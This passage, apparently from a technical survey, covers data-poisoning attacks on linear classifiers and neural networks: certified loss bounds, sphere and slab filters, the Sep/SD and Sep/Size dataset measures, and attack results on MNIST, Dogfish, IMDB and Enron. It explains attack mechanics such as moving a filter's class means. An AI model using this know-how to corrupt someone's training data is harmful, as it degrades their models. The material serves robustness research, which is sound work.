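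3. Add the loss on the poison points. Losses are never negative, so the total can only rise. The learner now minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises.
4. Swap the order of play. In the real game the learner moves second, because it trains after the attacker has chosen the poison. Let the learner fix its weights first instead, and let the attacker respond. This can only help the attacker, so again the total can only rise.

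After the swap, the weights no longer react to the poison. The attacker's best response is to put every poison point wherever the loss is highest, and the total becomes

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any feasible point

Every choice of θ gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one. The victim's trained model has the lowest total loss on the poisoned training set, so its total is no higher than that of θ on the same set, which is no higher than U(θ). U is also convex in θ, even when the feasible set is discrete, as with whole-number word counts, so any local minimum of U is a global minimum.

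In the example of twenty clean points on a line, ten are negatives at −1, two are positives at 0 and eight are positives at 3. The attacker adds one point, so ε is 5%. Suppose the attacker may place it anywhere from −1 to 3 with either label.

| Weights | Average clean loss | Highest loss on a feasible point | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, b = 1 (clean model) | 0 | 8 (negative at 3) | 0.40 |
| w = 0.5, b = −0.5 (poisoned model) | 0.15 | 2 (negative at 3 or positive at −1) | 0.25 |
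| w = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 1 (any point) | 1.05 |

The clean model fits the clean data perfectly but has a large loss on the worst feasible point, so a model that compromises between the two losses gives a smaller upper bound. The second row shows that no single poison point can push the total loss above 0.25 per clean example. A negatively labeled point at 3 reaches this limit, with a total loss of 5 over twenty clean examples, so it is an optimal single-point attack by this measure.

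That attack makes the model misclassify 10% of the clean points, while the certificate only rules out errors above 25%. The poison point's loss accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25. The other 0.15 comes from the two misclassified positives, which each have a loss of 1.5 but count as one mistake.

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with the original form of the min-max attack, which takes one training step for each poison point it adds until the budget is used up. The algorithm also calculates U for the current weights at every step, and the lowest value over all steps is the certificate. Training a model on the clean data plus the poison points gives the total loss that this attack achieves. The optimal attack's total loss lies between that loss and the certificate.

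Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between them is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is the extra loss per step from using its changing weights instead of the best fixed weights. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. A 3% budget gives about 390 steps on MNIST 1–7 but only 54 on Dogfish, so the guarantee is weaker on the smaller dataset. The guarantee covers only the total loss, so the attack may fall far short of the highest possible test error.

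### Certificates with ideal filters

A bound on the damage is useful only if the feasible set is small enough. Steinhardt and colleagues restrict it with two filters based on the class means, μ₊ and μ₋. The sphere filter removes a point with label y if it lies too far from the mean of its class:

keep x if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two means:

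keep x if |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y

Here μ₋y is the mean of the other class, and the defender chooses the limits r_y and s_y, for example to discard 30% of the data. The sphere stops the attacker from using arbitrarily distant points. The slab adds a tighter limit in the direction that separates the class means. When Koh and colleagues left out the slab filter, their influence attack reached 8% error on Dogfish with a 1% budget, compared with 5% when they included it.

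In the first set of experiments, the filters use the true class means, which a real defender would not know. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an "oracle" defence. If an attack succeeds against an ideal filter, a real filter is unlikely to do better.

With ideal filters, the two image datasets were very hard to poison. Even with a budget of 30%, the certificates limit an SVM's error to 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4% on either. The algorithm put most of its poison near a single point on the edge of the feasible set. Except at small budgets, the trained model fitted this poison almost perfectly, so the poison added little to the total loss, and the bound nearly matched the loss on the clean data.

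The same filters protected text much less well. A 3% budget raised the error on the IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%. (Koh and colleagues later reached 29% against filters that estimate the means from the data.) On both IMDB and Enron, a large gap remained between the certificate and the attack, partly because word counts must be whole numbers. A real attack must meet this requirement, but the bound ignores it, which keeps the bound valid but may loosen it. Steinhardt and colleagues could find approximate attack points for Enron with an integer solver, but IMDB was too large, so they rounded the points at random.

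They attribute IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant features, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. As a simplified example, suppose every feature varies by about 1 around its class mean. A typical clean point in d dimensions then lies about √d from the mean, so the sphere needs roughly that radius to keep the clean data. The radius is about 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels and 299 for IMDB's 89,527 words. An attacker can place poison at the full radius in a single direction, where clean points vary by only about 1. If the additional features are unrelated to the class, the poison can reach about ten times as far while the distance between the class means stays the same.

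### What the certificates assume

These certificates are approximate, mainly because of two assumptions. The first is that the training loss is close to the loss on fresh data. Steinhardt and colleagues justify it with a standard theorem that bounds the difference using the number of training examples and the largest score the classifier can give. For the 1,800 training images of Dogfish, at 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.08 for every unit of that score. A classifier needs scores of at least 1 to reach zero hinge loss, which makes the bound at least 0.08, nearly as large as the 10% certificate. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

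The second assumption is that the filter discards no important clean data. When Suya and colleagues sanitised data that contained no poison, the error rose from 1.2% to 2.4% on MNIST 1–7 and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Dogfish. These increases are small in absolute terms, but the first doubles the error.

The method also needs clean data, which a defender under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for testing a defence at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a deployed system. For example, a designer of an image classifier could check the planned filter on several known image datasets.

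### When the attacker can move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may contain poison. The attacker can exploit this by placing almost all the poison at one location. This pulls one class mean towards that location, which rotates the line through the two means, and the slab rotates with it. A point far on the wrong side of the other class can then pass the filter.

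This attack needs a large budget. Suppose each class has 1,000 clean points and all the poison has the same label. A 30% budget adds 600 poison points to one class and moves its mean 37.5% of the way to the poison. A 3% budget adds 60 points and moves the mean less than 6% of the way. Koh and colleagues likewise found that shifting the filter added little to their attacks at budgets of up to 3%.

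With a budget of 30%, the error on MNIST 1–7 reached 40%, compared with at most 4% when the filters used the true means. The error on Dogfish reached 22%. The average test hinge loss rose from 0.03 to 0.69 on MNIST 1–7 and from 0.05 to 0.59 on Dogfish.

Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that MNIST 1–7 is safe for budgets up to 5%, with a training loss of at most 0.12. This rules out the collapse seen at 30%, but it is weaker than the usual test of robustness, which requires that the error rise by no more than the budget. A loss of 0.12 only limits the error to about 12%, while the clean error is about 1%, so the bound doesn't exclude an increase of more than 5 percentage points.

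The bound is also harder to compute in this case. The poison points now affect one another through the filter, so the attacker's best response is no longer a single point. For SVMs, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four locations suffice, two in each class. In each class, one location has positive loss, and the other has zero loss and only moves the class mean. A solver finds the best four locations for given shares of the poison, and the algorithm tries many random shares. Random sampling can miss the worst case, so the bound is less reliable than the one for a fixed filter. The proof that the attack and the bound nearly match also fails, because a mixture of two permitted attacks may not pass the filter that results from it.

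### Bounds without a filter

Suya and colleagues minimised U for SVMs with no filter, so that only the data format limited the attacker. With a 3% budget, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Highest error from known attacks (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 8.7 | 34.9 |

The bound for MNIST 1–7 is almost three times as high as the bound with ideal filters, although the budget is a tenth as large. Without a filter, the worst feasible point can have a much larger loss, and U includes that loss in full.

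Suya and colleagues suspect that the best attacks would do much less damage than these bounds allow. The hinge loss overstates the number of mistakes, and the bound assumes an attacker who maximises the loss instead of the mistakes. An average hinge loss of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the points lie just on the wrong side of the boundary, or that the classifier makes no mistakes and gives every point a score of 0.8. The loss on the poison further widens the gap between the bound and the damage, as in the example with twenty points.

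For Dogfish, the assumption about training and test loss is also doubtful because the attacks overfitted the test images. Strictly speaking, the 34.9% bound applies to the training images and is not guaranteed to hold for the test error.

The bounds rank the two datasets in the same order as the attacks do, but two datasets are too few to show that this holds generally. Both bounds also allow an increase far above 3 points, so they can't confirm that MNIST 1–7 is robust.

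Suya and colleagues also derive a simpler bound by evaluating U at the clean model. For the hinge loss, it is

error ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + width of the feasible set along the clean weights)

This bound holds if the clean model's decision boundary passes through the feasible set, as it normally does. It is looser than the minimum of U but shows directly how the width of the feasible set affects the guarantee. With a 3% budget, each additional unit of width adds 0.03 to the bound. In the example with twenty points, the width is 8 and the bound is 0.45, while the exact value of U at the clean model is 0.40 and the lowest value in the table is 0.25.

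### Tighter bounds for logistic regression

Exact answers are hard to compute even for simpler versions of the problem. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only change labels and wants to change the prediction for a single test point. They proved that finding a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead.

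To bound the damage to logistic regression, Costa and colleagues maximise the loss on the clean data alone, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues add the loss on the poison and swap the order in which the attacker and learner move. The gradients must cancel at the poisoned model, and this condition contains products of unknown weights and unknown poison features. A solver replaces each product with linear limits that hold over a given range, then splits the ranges to tighten the limits. The bound covers only attackers whose numbers of positive and negative poison points differ by at most one, because the method fixes the labels in advance.

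Costa and colleagues compare their bounds with a simpler one. The learner can always choose zero weights, which gives every example a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, so its total loss can never exceed the total at zero weights. Their method improved on this simple bound in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, while a more direct formulation never did. After an hour, the gap between the bound and the best attack ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%.

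These bounds on loss also limit the error. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so dividing the bound by log 2 gives the maximum number of mistakes on the clean training data. The last column of the table is calculated here from the published figures for a 5% budget. The accuracy drops come from local attacks and are averaged over five splits of the data, while the bounds come from one split.

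| Dataset | Accuracy drop under attack (points) | Upper bound on total clean loss | Implied limit on training error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 73.8 | 52 |
| College | 14.4 | 126.1 | 78 |
| OJ (choice of orange juice) | 3.5 | 180.4 | 81 |
| fgl (types of glass) | 1.5 | 36.4 | 82 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 62.5 | 85 |
| Banknote | 13.2 | 248.6 | 87 |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 967.4 | none |
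| Smarket (stock market) | 1.2 | 272.9 | none |

None of these bounds would reassure a defender. For Spambase and Smarket, the bound on the loss is high enough to allow every training example to be misclassified.

The limits also rank the datasets differently from the attacks. College has a lower limit than fgl, although the attack reduced its accuracy by almost ten times as much. Smarket has the smallest accuracy drop and the highest limit, because its clean model predicts the direction of the stock market correctly only 51% of the time and so already has a high loss. Its 4.2% gap between the attack and the limit is also the smallest, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the clean model was barely better than guessing.

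### Other kinds of model

The method of Steinhardt and colleagues fails for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. An attacker might steer training into a poor solution that does not minimize the total loss, and the argument for U would no longer apply. Newer methods bound the training process itself. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) covers attackers who know the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives upper bounds on the success of untargeted attacks, including the mean squared error they can cause on a household electricity dataset. For classifiers, it can also certify accuracy by proving that a certain share of predictions remains correct under any permitted attack. The attackers it considers can manipulate part of the training data without adding points, so its results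 are not directly comparable with bounds based on U.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) introduced a proof method for decision trees several years earlier. Nobody appears to have run any of these newer methods on all the datasets in the main attack comparison, so it is unknown whether tighter certificates would separate Enron from MNIST 1–7 as clearly as the attacks do.

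## Dataset measurements that predict damage

Certificates require a separate optimisation for each dataset, and existing certificates are too loose to distinguish robust datasets from vulnerable ones. To compare datasets, Suya and colleagues train a model on clean data and measure how the classes and the feasible set lie along its weight vector. These measurements take almost no computing time and require no attack. The evidence that they predict damage comes from eight benchmark tasks and a few experiments that deliberately alter a dataset or its feasible set.

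### Sep, SD and Size

A linear classifier uses an input x only through the number w·x. All three measurements describe that number, with w set to the clean model's weights:

Sep = |mean of w·x over positives − mean of w·x over negatives|

SD = √(p₊V₊ + p₋V₋)

Size = highest w·x in C − lowest w·x in C

V₊ and V₋ are the variances of w·x within each class, p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes, and C is the feasible set. Doubling the weights doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Sep/SD is the distance between the class means of w·x divided by the spread within a class, and Sep/Size is the same distance divided by the range of w·x available to the attacker. A dataset with a high value of either ratio should be hard to poison.

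In the example of twenty points on a line, the clean model has w = 2. The ten negatives at −1 have w·x = −2. Two of the positives have w·x = 0 and the other eight have w·x = 6, so their mean is 4.8. Sep is therefore 6.8, and SD is 1.70. The attacker may use any x from −1 to 3, so Size is 8. Sep/SD is 4.0 and Sep/Size is 0.85.

When the feasible set limits each feature separately, Size has a simple form:

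Size = sum over features of |wᵢ| × (highest permitted value − lowest permitted value)

Every feature with a non-zero weight adds to Size, even if it barely helps to separate the classes, so datasets with many features tend to have a low Sep/Size. Size also depends on the permitted feature values, which are partly a modelling choice. They run from 0 to 1 for digits, and for Dogfish and Enron, Suya and colleagues used the lowest and highest values in the clean training and test data. Enron's Size is finite only because of this choice, since word counts have no upper limit.

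### The bound behind the ratios

An upper bound, obtained by evaluating U(θ) at the clean model, gives theoretical support for the measurements. The poisoned model minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so its combined loss is no higher than the clean model's. Under the clean model, the poison point with the highest loss has the wrong label and lies at one end of the feasible set. If the clean boundary passes through the feasible set, that point's score is at most Size away from zero.

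The result is

error ≤ clean loss + ε × (loss at a signed score of −Size)

For the hinge loss, the last factor is 1 + Size. For the logistic loss, it is log(1 + e^Size), which is almost exactly Size once Size exceeds 5. (The logistic loss is only 0.69 at the boundary, so the right-hand side then needs dividing by log 2 to bound the error.)

The same argument explains why Size limits the damage one poison point can do. The clean model's hinge loss on each poison point is at most 1 + Size. The learner picks a harmful model only if its total loss is lower, so that model's loss on the clean data can exceed the clean model's by at most 1 + Size per poison point. Each misclassified clean point adds at least 1 to the loss. If the clean model has zero loss on the clean data and Size is 8, one poison point can therefore cause at most nine mistakes on the training set. In the twenty-point example,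 it caused two.

Sep and SD affect the formula only through the clean loss. If the signed scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, Sep/SD is 4 and the average hinge loss is 0.08. Raising the standard deviation to 2 lowers Sep/SD to 2 and raises the loss to 0.40.

The bound is a very weak numerical guarantee. With two equally large classes, a 3% poisoning budget and a Sep/Size of 0.23 (the value for MNIST 1–7), it is at least 29% whatever the length of the weight vector, because shorter weights reduce Size but raise the clean loss. At Dogfish's Sep/Size of 0.05, it always exceeds 100%. The theorem supports the direction of each effect but not its amount. An upper bound also cannot show that a dataset with a large Size is vulnerable, so evidence that the ratios predict damage has to come from experiments.

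### The fit on eight benchmarks

The table lists the ratios for a linear SVM next to the error increases from the attack experiments. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios on clean test data twice, once with only the points that the clean model classifies correctly and once with all points.

| Dataset | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD, correct points | Sep/Size, correct points | Sep/SD, all points | Sep/Size, all points |
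|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 5.58 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 6.70 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 0.18 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 3.71 | 0.13 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 | 4.94 | 0.05 |
| IMDB (attack with filters in place) | 19.1 (17.3 according to Koh and colleagues) | 2.57 | 0.002 | 1.95 | 0.001 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
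| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The three datasets with the least damage have the highest ratios on correctly classified points, and the text datasets have the lowest. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between these ratios and the error increase is −0.87 for Sep/SD and −0.83 for Sep/Size. The eight rows come from only five separate sources of data, so they are not all independent tests. The three digit tasks share a source and a pixel format, and Filtered Enron is Enron with 3% of its points removed.

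Adult fits the Sep/SD pattern only if the misclassified points are left out. With all points, its Sep/SD is 1.45, close to Enron's, although poisoning barely hurts it. Suya and colleagues argue for leaving those points out because the error increase counts only new mistakes. That is reasonable, but removing points on the wrong side also automatically pushes the classes apart. For two bell curves with a Sep/SD of 1.45, it would raise the ratio to about 3.0. Adult's jump to 9.65, the highest value in the table, must come from some other feature of its scores, and it's hard to believe that a task with a 21.5% base error is better separated than MNIST 1–7 in any useful sense. With logistic regression, Adult's Sep/SD on correctly classified points is 4.62, below Dogfish's 5.03, yet Adult's error rose by 2.5 points and Dogfish's by 6.8. Sep/Size fits Adult better, placing it above MNIST 4–9 whether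 or not the misclassified points are included.

When computed on all points, Sep/SD follows the total poisoned error more closely than it follows the increase in error, as Suya and colleagues note. Sorting the eight datasets by poisoned error or by this version of Sep/SD gives the same order, except that Adult and IMDB swap. Some of that agreement is automatic because the poisoned error includes the base error, which is usually high when classes are poorly separated.

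Sep/SD and Sep/Size give opposite predictions for Dogfish and MNIST 4–9. Dogfish has the higher Sep/SD, which should make it less vulnerable, but its Sep/Size is about a third of MNIST 4–9's, which should make it more vulnerable. The measured damage was slightly greater on Dogfish, as Sep/Size predicts, but the gap is 1.3 points and the Dogfish figure is uncertain because the attacks overfitted its test images. The theory doesn't specify how to weigh the two ratios against each other.

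IMDB has by far the lowest Sep/Size but not the largest damage. Its error increase comes from an attack that had to pass filters, which shrink Size, so the ratio and the damage may not describe the same feasible set. The fairer comparison is with Enron under filters, where Koh and colleagues measured an increase of about 21 points, still more than on IMDB. Sep/SD ranks these two datasets correctly.

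Filtered Enron suggests that Sep/SD can be low for reasons other than having more points near the boundary, which is the explanation Suya and colleagues give in their conference slides. They removed the points nearest the boundary to make this dataset, and the clean model classifies 99.8% of it correctly, but its ratio is still 1.18. Two bell curves with that ratio would overlap so much that 28% of points fell on the wrong side, so Enron's scores can't be bell-shaped. Some of the spread must come from emails far out on the correct side, and those don't seem likely to make the dataset vulnerable in themselves.

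### Changing one dataset on purpose

Differences between datasets can have many causes, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1–7 and repeated the attacks at a 3% budget. They first let the attacker use pixel values above 1. Such images are invalid, so the test is hypothetical, but it leaves the clean data, the clean model, the base error (1.2%) and Sep/SD (6.25) unchanged.

| Highest permitted pixel value | Error increase (points) | Sep/Size |
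|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.02 |

Each extra unit of pixel range adds about 1.5 points on average. The experiment changes only how much room the attacker has, so the extra room caused the extra damage on this dataset, at least under the attacks tested. At a maximum pixel value of 5, Sep/Size is the same as for Dogfish, and the damage is nearly the same.

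Changing Sep/SD required altering the data itself. Several copies of the 3% of correctly classified points closest to the clean boundary replaced the correctly classified points farthest from it, in both the training and test data.

| Copies of near-boundary points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Base error (%) | Error increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5.78 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
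| 2 | 5.48 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5.02 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 4.62 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 8.1 |

The damage more than triples while the base error stays near 1%. With ten copies, the points that were originally the nearest 3% make up about a third of the data, so a small shift of the boundary causes many more mistakes. This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with pixel values, because Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.12 along with Sep/SD. Widening the pixel range to 2 also lowers Sep/Size to 0.12, but that alone raised the error increase to only 3.6 points. The other 4.5 points presumably come from the lower Sep/SD or from something else that changed with it.

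### Filters and a different direction

Data sanitisation shrinks the feasible set, which should lower Size without changing the classes. Suya and colleagues tested this by combining the sphere and slab filters. They attacked MNIST 1–7 with a 10% budget because a 3% budget caused too little damage for a filter to prevent.

| Dataset (budget) | Error increase without and with filters (points) | Sep/Size without and with filters | Sep/SD |
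|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 (10%) | 7.7 → 1.0 | 0.23 → 0.43 | 6.25 |
| Dogfish (3%) | 7.9 → 4.3 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 5.14 |
| Enron (3%) | 31.9 → 25.6 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 1.18 |

Damage fell as Sep/Size rose on all three datasets, but not in proportion. On Enron, Sep/Size rose roughly tenfold and damage fell by only a fifth.

Combining these results with the MNIST experiments gives four cases with nearly the same Sep/Size and a 3% budget:

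| Case | Sep/Size | Sep/SD | Error increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, pixel values up to 2 | 0.12 | 6.25 | 3.6 |
| Dogfish with filters | 0.12 | 5.14 | 4.3 |
| MNIST 1–7, ten copies of near-boundary points | 0.12 | 4.55 | 8.1 |
| Enron with filters | 0.11 | 1.18 | 25.6 |

When Sep/Size is roughly constant, the damage rises as Sep/SD falls. This is better evidence for using both ratios together than either column of the benchmark table provides, but it comes from four cases, two of them with filters.

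Suya and colleagues also measured Sep/SD and Sep/Size along the weights that minimise the upper bound U, instead of the clean model's weights. On MNIST 1–7, Sep/SD went from 6.25 to 6.51 and Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.52. On Dogfish, Sep/SD went from 5.14 to 4.43 and Sep/Size from 0.05 to 0.19. MNIST 1–7 still looks safer on both ratios, but this compares only two datasets. Sep/Size more than doubled on both, and Dogfish's new value is close to the old value for MNIST 1–7, so a cut-off chosen for one direction would be wrong for the other.

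### What the ratios leave out

The ratios do not predict a specific error value. Suya and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a tighter version of the bound might help. The ratios also cannot confirm that a dataset is safe, because the error increases they are compared with come from known attacks. A better attack on MNIST 1–7 would change how well the ratios fit the error increases without changing either ratio.

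These measurements also miss structure outside the chosen direction. In the mirrored form of Long and Servedio's example, half of the points are positive and half negative, and the clean weights give every point a signed score of exactly 1. Sep is therefore 2, SD is zero and Sep/SD is infinite. The attacker can place points anywhere within distance 1 of the origin, which makes Sep/Size about 0.10, much like the four cases above. Yet a 3% budget raises the error from 0 to 29%. The vulnerable 29% of points differ from the rest in a direction that the scores don't capture.

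Suya and colleagues describe their results as correlations, speculate that the factors cause the differences, and call the MNIST experiments preliminary. The pixel-range test is strong evidence that Size has a causal effect on one dataset. The evidence for Sep/SD is weaker. In the synthetic bell-curve experiment, which kept the feasible set fixed, the poisoned error fell as Sep/SD rose, but most of the predicted error was there before the attack. On MNIST 1–7, Sep/Size changed along with Sep/SD.

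The measures depend on the learner as well as the data. Switching from the SVM to logistic regression on the same census records lowers Adult's Sep/SD from 9.65 to 4.62. Someone who publishes a dataset for others to train on would want a property that holds for any reasonable learner, and Suya and colleagues say their measures do not provide one.

With more than two classes, the ratios depend on which classes are compared. For the ten MNIST digits, Suya and colleagues compute the ratios for each pair of digits and keep the lowest, because an attacker would aim at the weakest pair. For a linear SVM, the lowest Sep/SD is 2.23 and the lowest Sep/Size is 0.03, well below the values for any of the three digit pairs above. This fits the greater damage on the full task. For logistic regression, the lowest values are 1.15 and 0.02, and the error increase is 22.9 points. That increase matches the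 result of Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling attack with unrestricted pixel values. The same attack increased error by 11.3 points when pixel values were confined to the range of the clean data, so part of the apparent agreement between low ratios and high damage may come from giving the attacker more freedom than the ratio accounts for.

### Newer datasets and other predictors

Nobody appears to have published Sep/SD and Sep/Size for a new set of benchmarks since 2023. Costa and colleagues compared the damage to logistic regression across datasets and suggest two possible explanations for the differences: the size of the clean model's scores and how sensitive its fitted weights are to poison. Score size is related to Sep, but none of the three measurements directly captures sensitivity.

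Smarket, one of their datasets, also exposes a weakness in the ratios. Its clean model is right only 51.2% of the time, and poisoning lowered its accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. If the model's scores formed two equal bell curves, Sep/SD would be about 0.06 on all points and about 2.7 on the correctly classified ones. Both values would put Smarket among the vulnerable datasets, but it has little accuracy to lose, since even reversing every prediction would lower accuracy by only 2.4 points. Leaving out misclassified points solved the problem for Adult but would not solve it for a task like Smarket.

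Data-complexity measures use a dataset's geometry to describe how hard it is to classify. A standard example is Fisher's ratio, the squared distance between two class means on one feature divided by the sum of the class variances. It is close to the square of Sep/SD for that feature. *Causative label flip attack detection with data complexity measures* trains a classifier on such measures, with each dataset as one example, to recognise datasets in which an attacker has flipped labels. It reports a clear separation between clean and attacked datasets, and uses the classifier's output to choose between a robust learner and an ordinary one.

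*Poison is Not Traceless* (2023) introduces Diva, a method for estimating how much poisoning has reduced a classifier's accuracy, regardless of the number of poison points. Diva trains a model on complexity measures to estimate the accuracy the classifier would have had on clean data, then compares this with the accuracy observed on the suspect data. Both methods diagnose a dataset after an attack, whereas Sep, SD and Size are meant to compare clean datasets beforehand.

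Complexity measures could in principle predict damage as well, but measures of the clean data alone ignore the limits on the attacker's points. For MNIST 1–7, any such measure has the same value whether the attacker's pixel values are capped at 1 or at 10, but the damage differs by 13 points, so a useful predictor has to include the feasible set (the points the attacker is allowed to add).

Predicting damage may also require accounting for what the attacker knows. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) studies attackers who craft poison on a substitute model and use it against the real one. Using a linear approximation of the loss under attack, it finds that success depends on the vulnerability of the target model, the complexity of the substitute, and how well the two align. Two of these factors involve the substitute, so attackers who choose different substitutes can do different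 amounts of damage to the same victim and dataset. *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025) proposes predictors of attack difficulty, but for attacks on a single test example, which can leave the overall error almost unchanged.

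## How the class of models and the features change vulnerability

Sep/SD and Sep/Size come from a linear model trained on clean data, so they depend on both the dataset and the learner. Changing the learner can change the damage about as much as changing the data. The features matter too, because many practitioners now train only a linear classifier on the output of a network someone else trained. Most of the evidence on both points comes from image datasets.

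### The same digits under three models

In 2022, Lu and colleagues attacked logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network, each trained on all ten MNIST digits. Their attack makes the poison with a second network, the generator, which takes clean images and their labels and returns altered images with the correct labels unchanged. In each round, the generator takes one step and the victim model takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned data together. The generator steps in the direction that most raises the victim's loss on held-out data, after accounting for how the victim's parameters will respond.

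The table shows the accuracy drops at a 3% budget, along with those from the Gradient Canceling attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2023. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs in 10 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Dataset and model | Clean error (%) | 2022 attack (points) | 2023 attack, pixel values limited (points) | 2023 attack, no limits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.65 | 2.79 | 11.28 | 22.97 |
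| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.96 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.87 | 1.11 | 5.87 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 30.56 | 4.29 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.05 | 5.54 | – | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 33.35 | 4.42 | – | 13.22 |

From the 2022 results on MNIST, Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression, and that the convolutional network is the most robust. The other results in the table support only the comparison with logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, the larger network, ResNet-18, lost more accuracy than the small one. On MNIST, the stronger 2023 attack damaged the convolutional network more than the plain three-layer network, whether or not the pixel values were limited. The convolutional network was also damaged more at a budget of 0.8%, where accuracy fell by 8.25 points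 for logistic regression, 2.25 for the three-layer network and 2.77 for the convolutional network. The same was true when the defender used Sever, a filter that discards training points with outlying gradients.

Neural networks appeared robust in 2022 partly because the attacks were weak. The best older attack matched the new one on logistic regression, lowering accuracy by 2.79 points, but lowered it by only 0.37 on the three-layer network and 0.09 on the convolutional one. The original min-max attack even raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.42 points. Several of these older attacks assume a convex loss, which networks don't have. They are also slow. The strongest older attack on the networks took 27 hours against logistic regression and 2,153 hours, or about three months, against the convolutional network, which leaves little time for tuning.

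The 2023 comparison is also flawed, because Gradient Canceling steers training towards a target model and the targets were not equally bad. For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues chose a target that changes the clean parameters by a relative amount of 1 and lowers accuracy by 70.87 points. For the two networks, the relative change was only 0.5, and the targets lower accuracy by 20.03 and 24.78 points. On all three models, the 3% attack caused between 30% and 39% of the target's accuracy loss. By this measure the models are about equally vulnerable, and much of the gap in the table comes from the more damaging target used for logistic regression.

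Whether the convolutional network looks more vulnerable than logistic regression also depends on whether we compare the relative increase in error or the error after the attack. With limited pixel values, the 2023 attack multiplies the error of logistic regression by about 2.5 and that of the convolutional network by almost 8. But the poisoned error is still much higher for logistic regression (18.9%) than for the convolutional network (6.7%) or the three-layer network (5.2%). The convolutional network is the most accurate of the three on clean data, while the three-layer network is the most accurate after the attack.

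### Why a network is harder to steer

To make a linear model learn chosen weights, the poison has to cancel the clean data's gradient for one set of weights. In a network it has to cancel the gradients of every layer at the same time, and an input that cancels the gradient in one layer may not do so in another. Lu and colleagues prove that the final layer alone gives a necessary condition. If no permitted poison can cancel the gradient there, the target is unreachable. Poison that does cancel it may still fail in the earlier layers, so for a network τ can rule out a target but cannot show that one is reachable.

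Even poison that cancels every gradient may fail, because a network's loss has many stationary points and a victim who retrains from different starting weights may end at a different one. Every retraining run in the experiments above started from the same random seed, which a real attacker can't count on.

Kernel methods fall between the two cases. They use a fixed map to turn each input into features and then fit a linear model, so the theory for linear models applies to the features. But the attacker may not be able to place points anywhere in feature space. The common Gaussian kernel, for example, gives every input a feature vector of length 1, so under the hinge loss no poison point can pull harder on the model than a clean one, however extreme its raw values. Distant points therefore lose the advantage they had in Long and Servedio's example, although clean points can still cancel one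 another and let the poison determine the fitted model.

### Ten digits or two

Poisoning seems to raise the error of linear models much more on all ten digits than on pairs of digits. At a 3% budget, logistic regression's error rose by 11.28 points on all ten digits under Gradient Canceling with limited pixels, compared with 1.8 to 5.8 points on the pairs. For a linear SVM, Suya and colleagues quote an increase of 8.0 points on ten digits even though the defender used filters, compared with 2.4 to 6.6 points on the pairs without filters.

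One reason is that the attacker can choose which classes to target. With 60,000 training images, 3% is 1,800 poison points. Fours and nines together make up about 11,800 of the images, so putting all the poison there gives an effective budget of about 15% on that pair. The gain is limited because the pair is only a fifth of the test set, so reducing accuracy on it to chance adds about 10 percentage points to the overall error.

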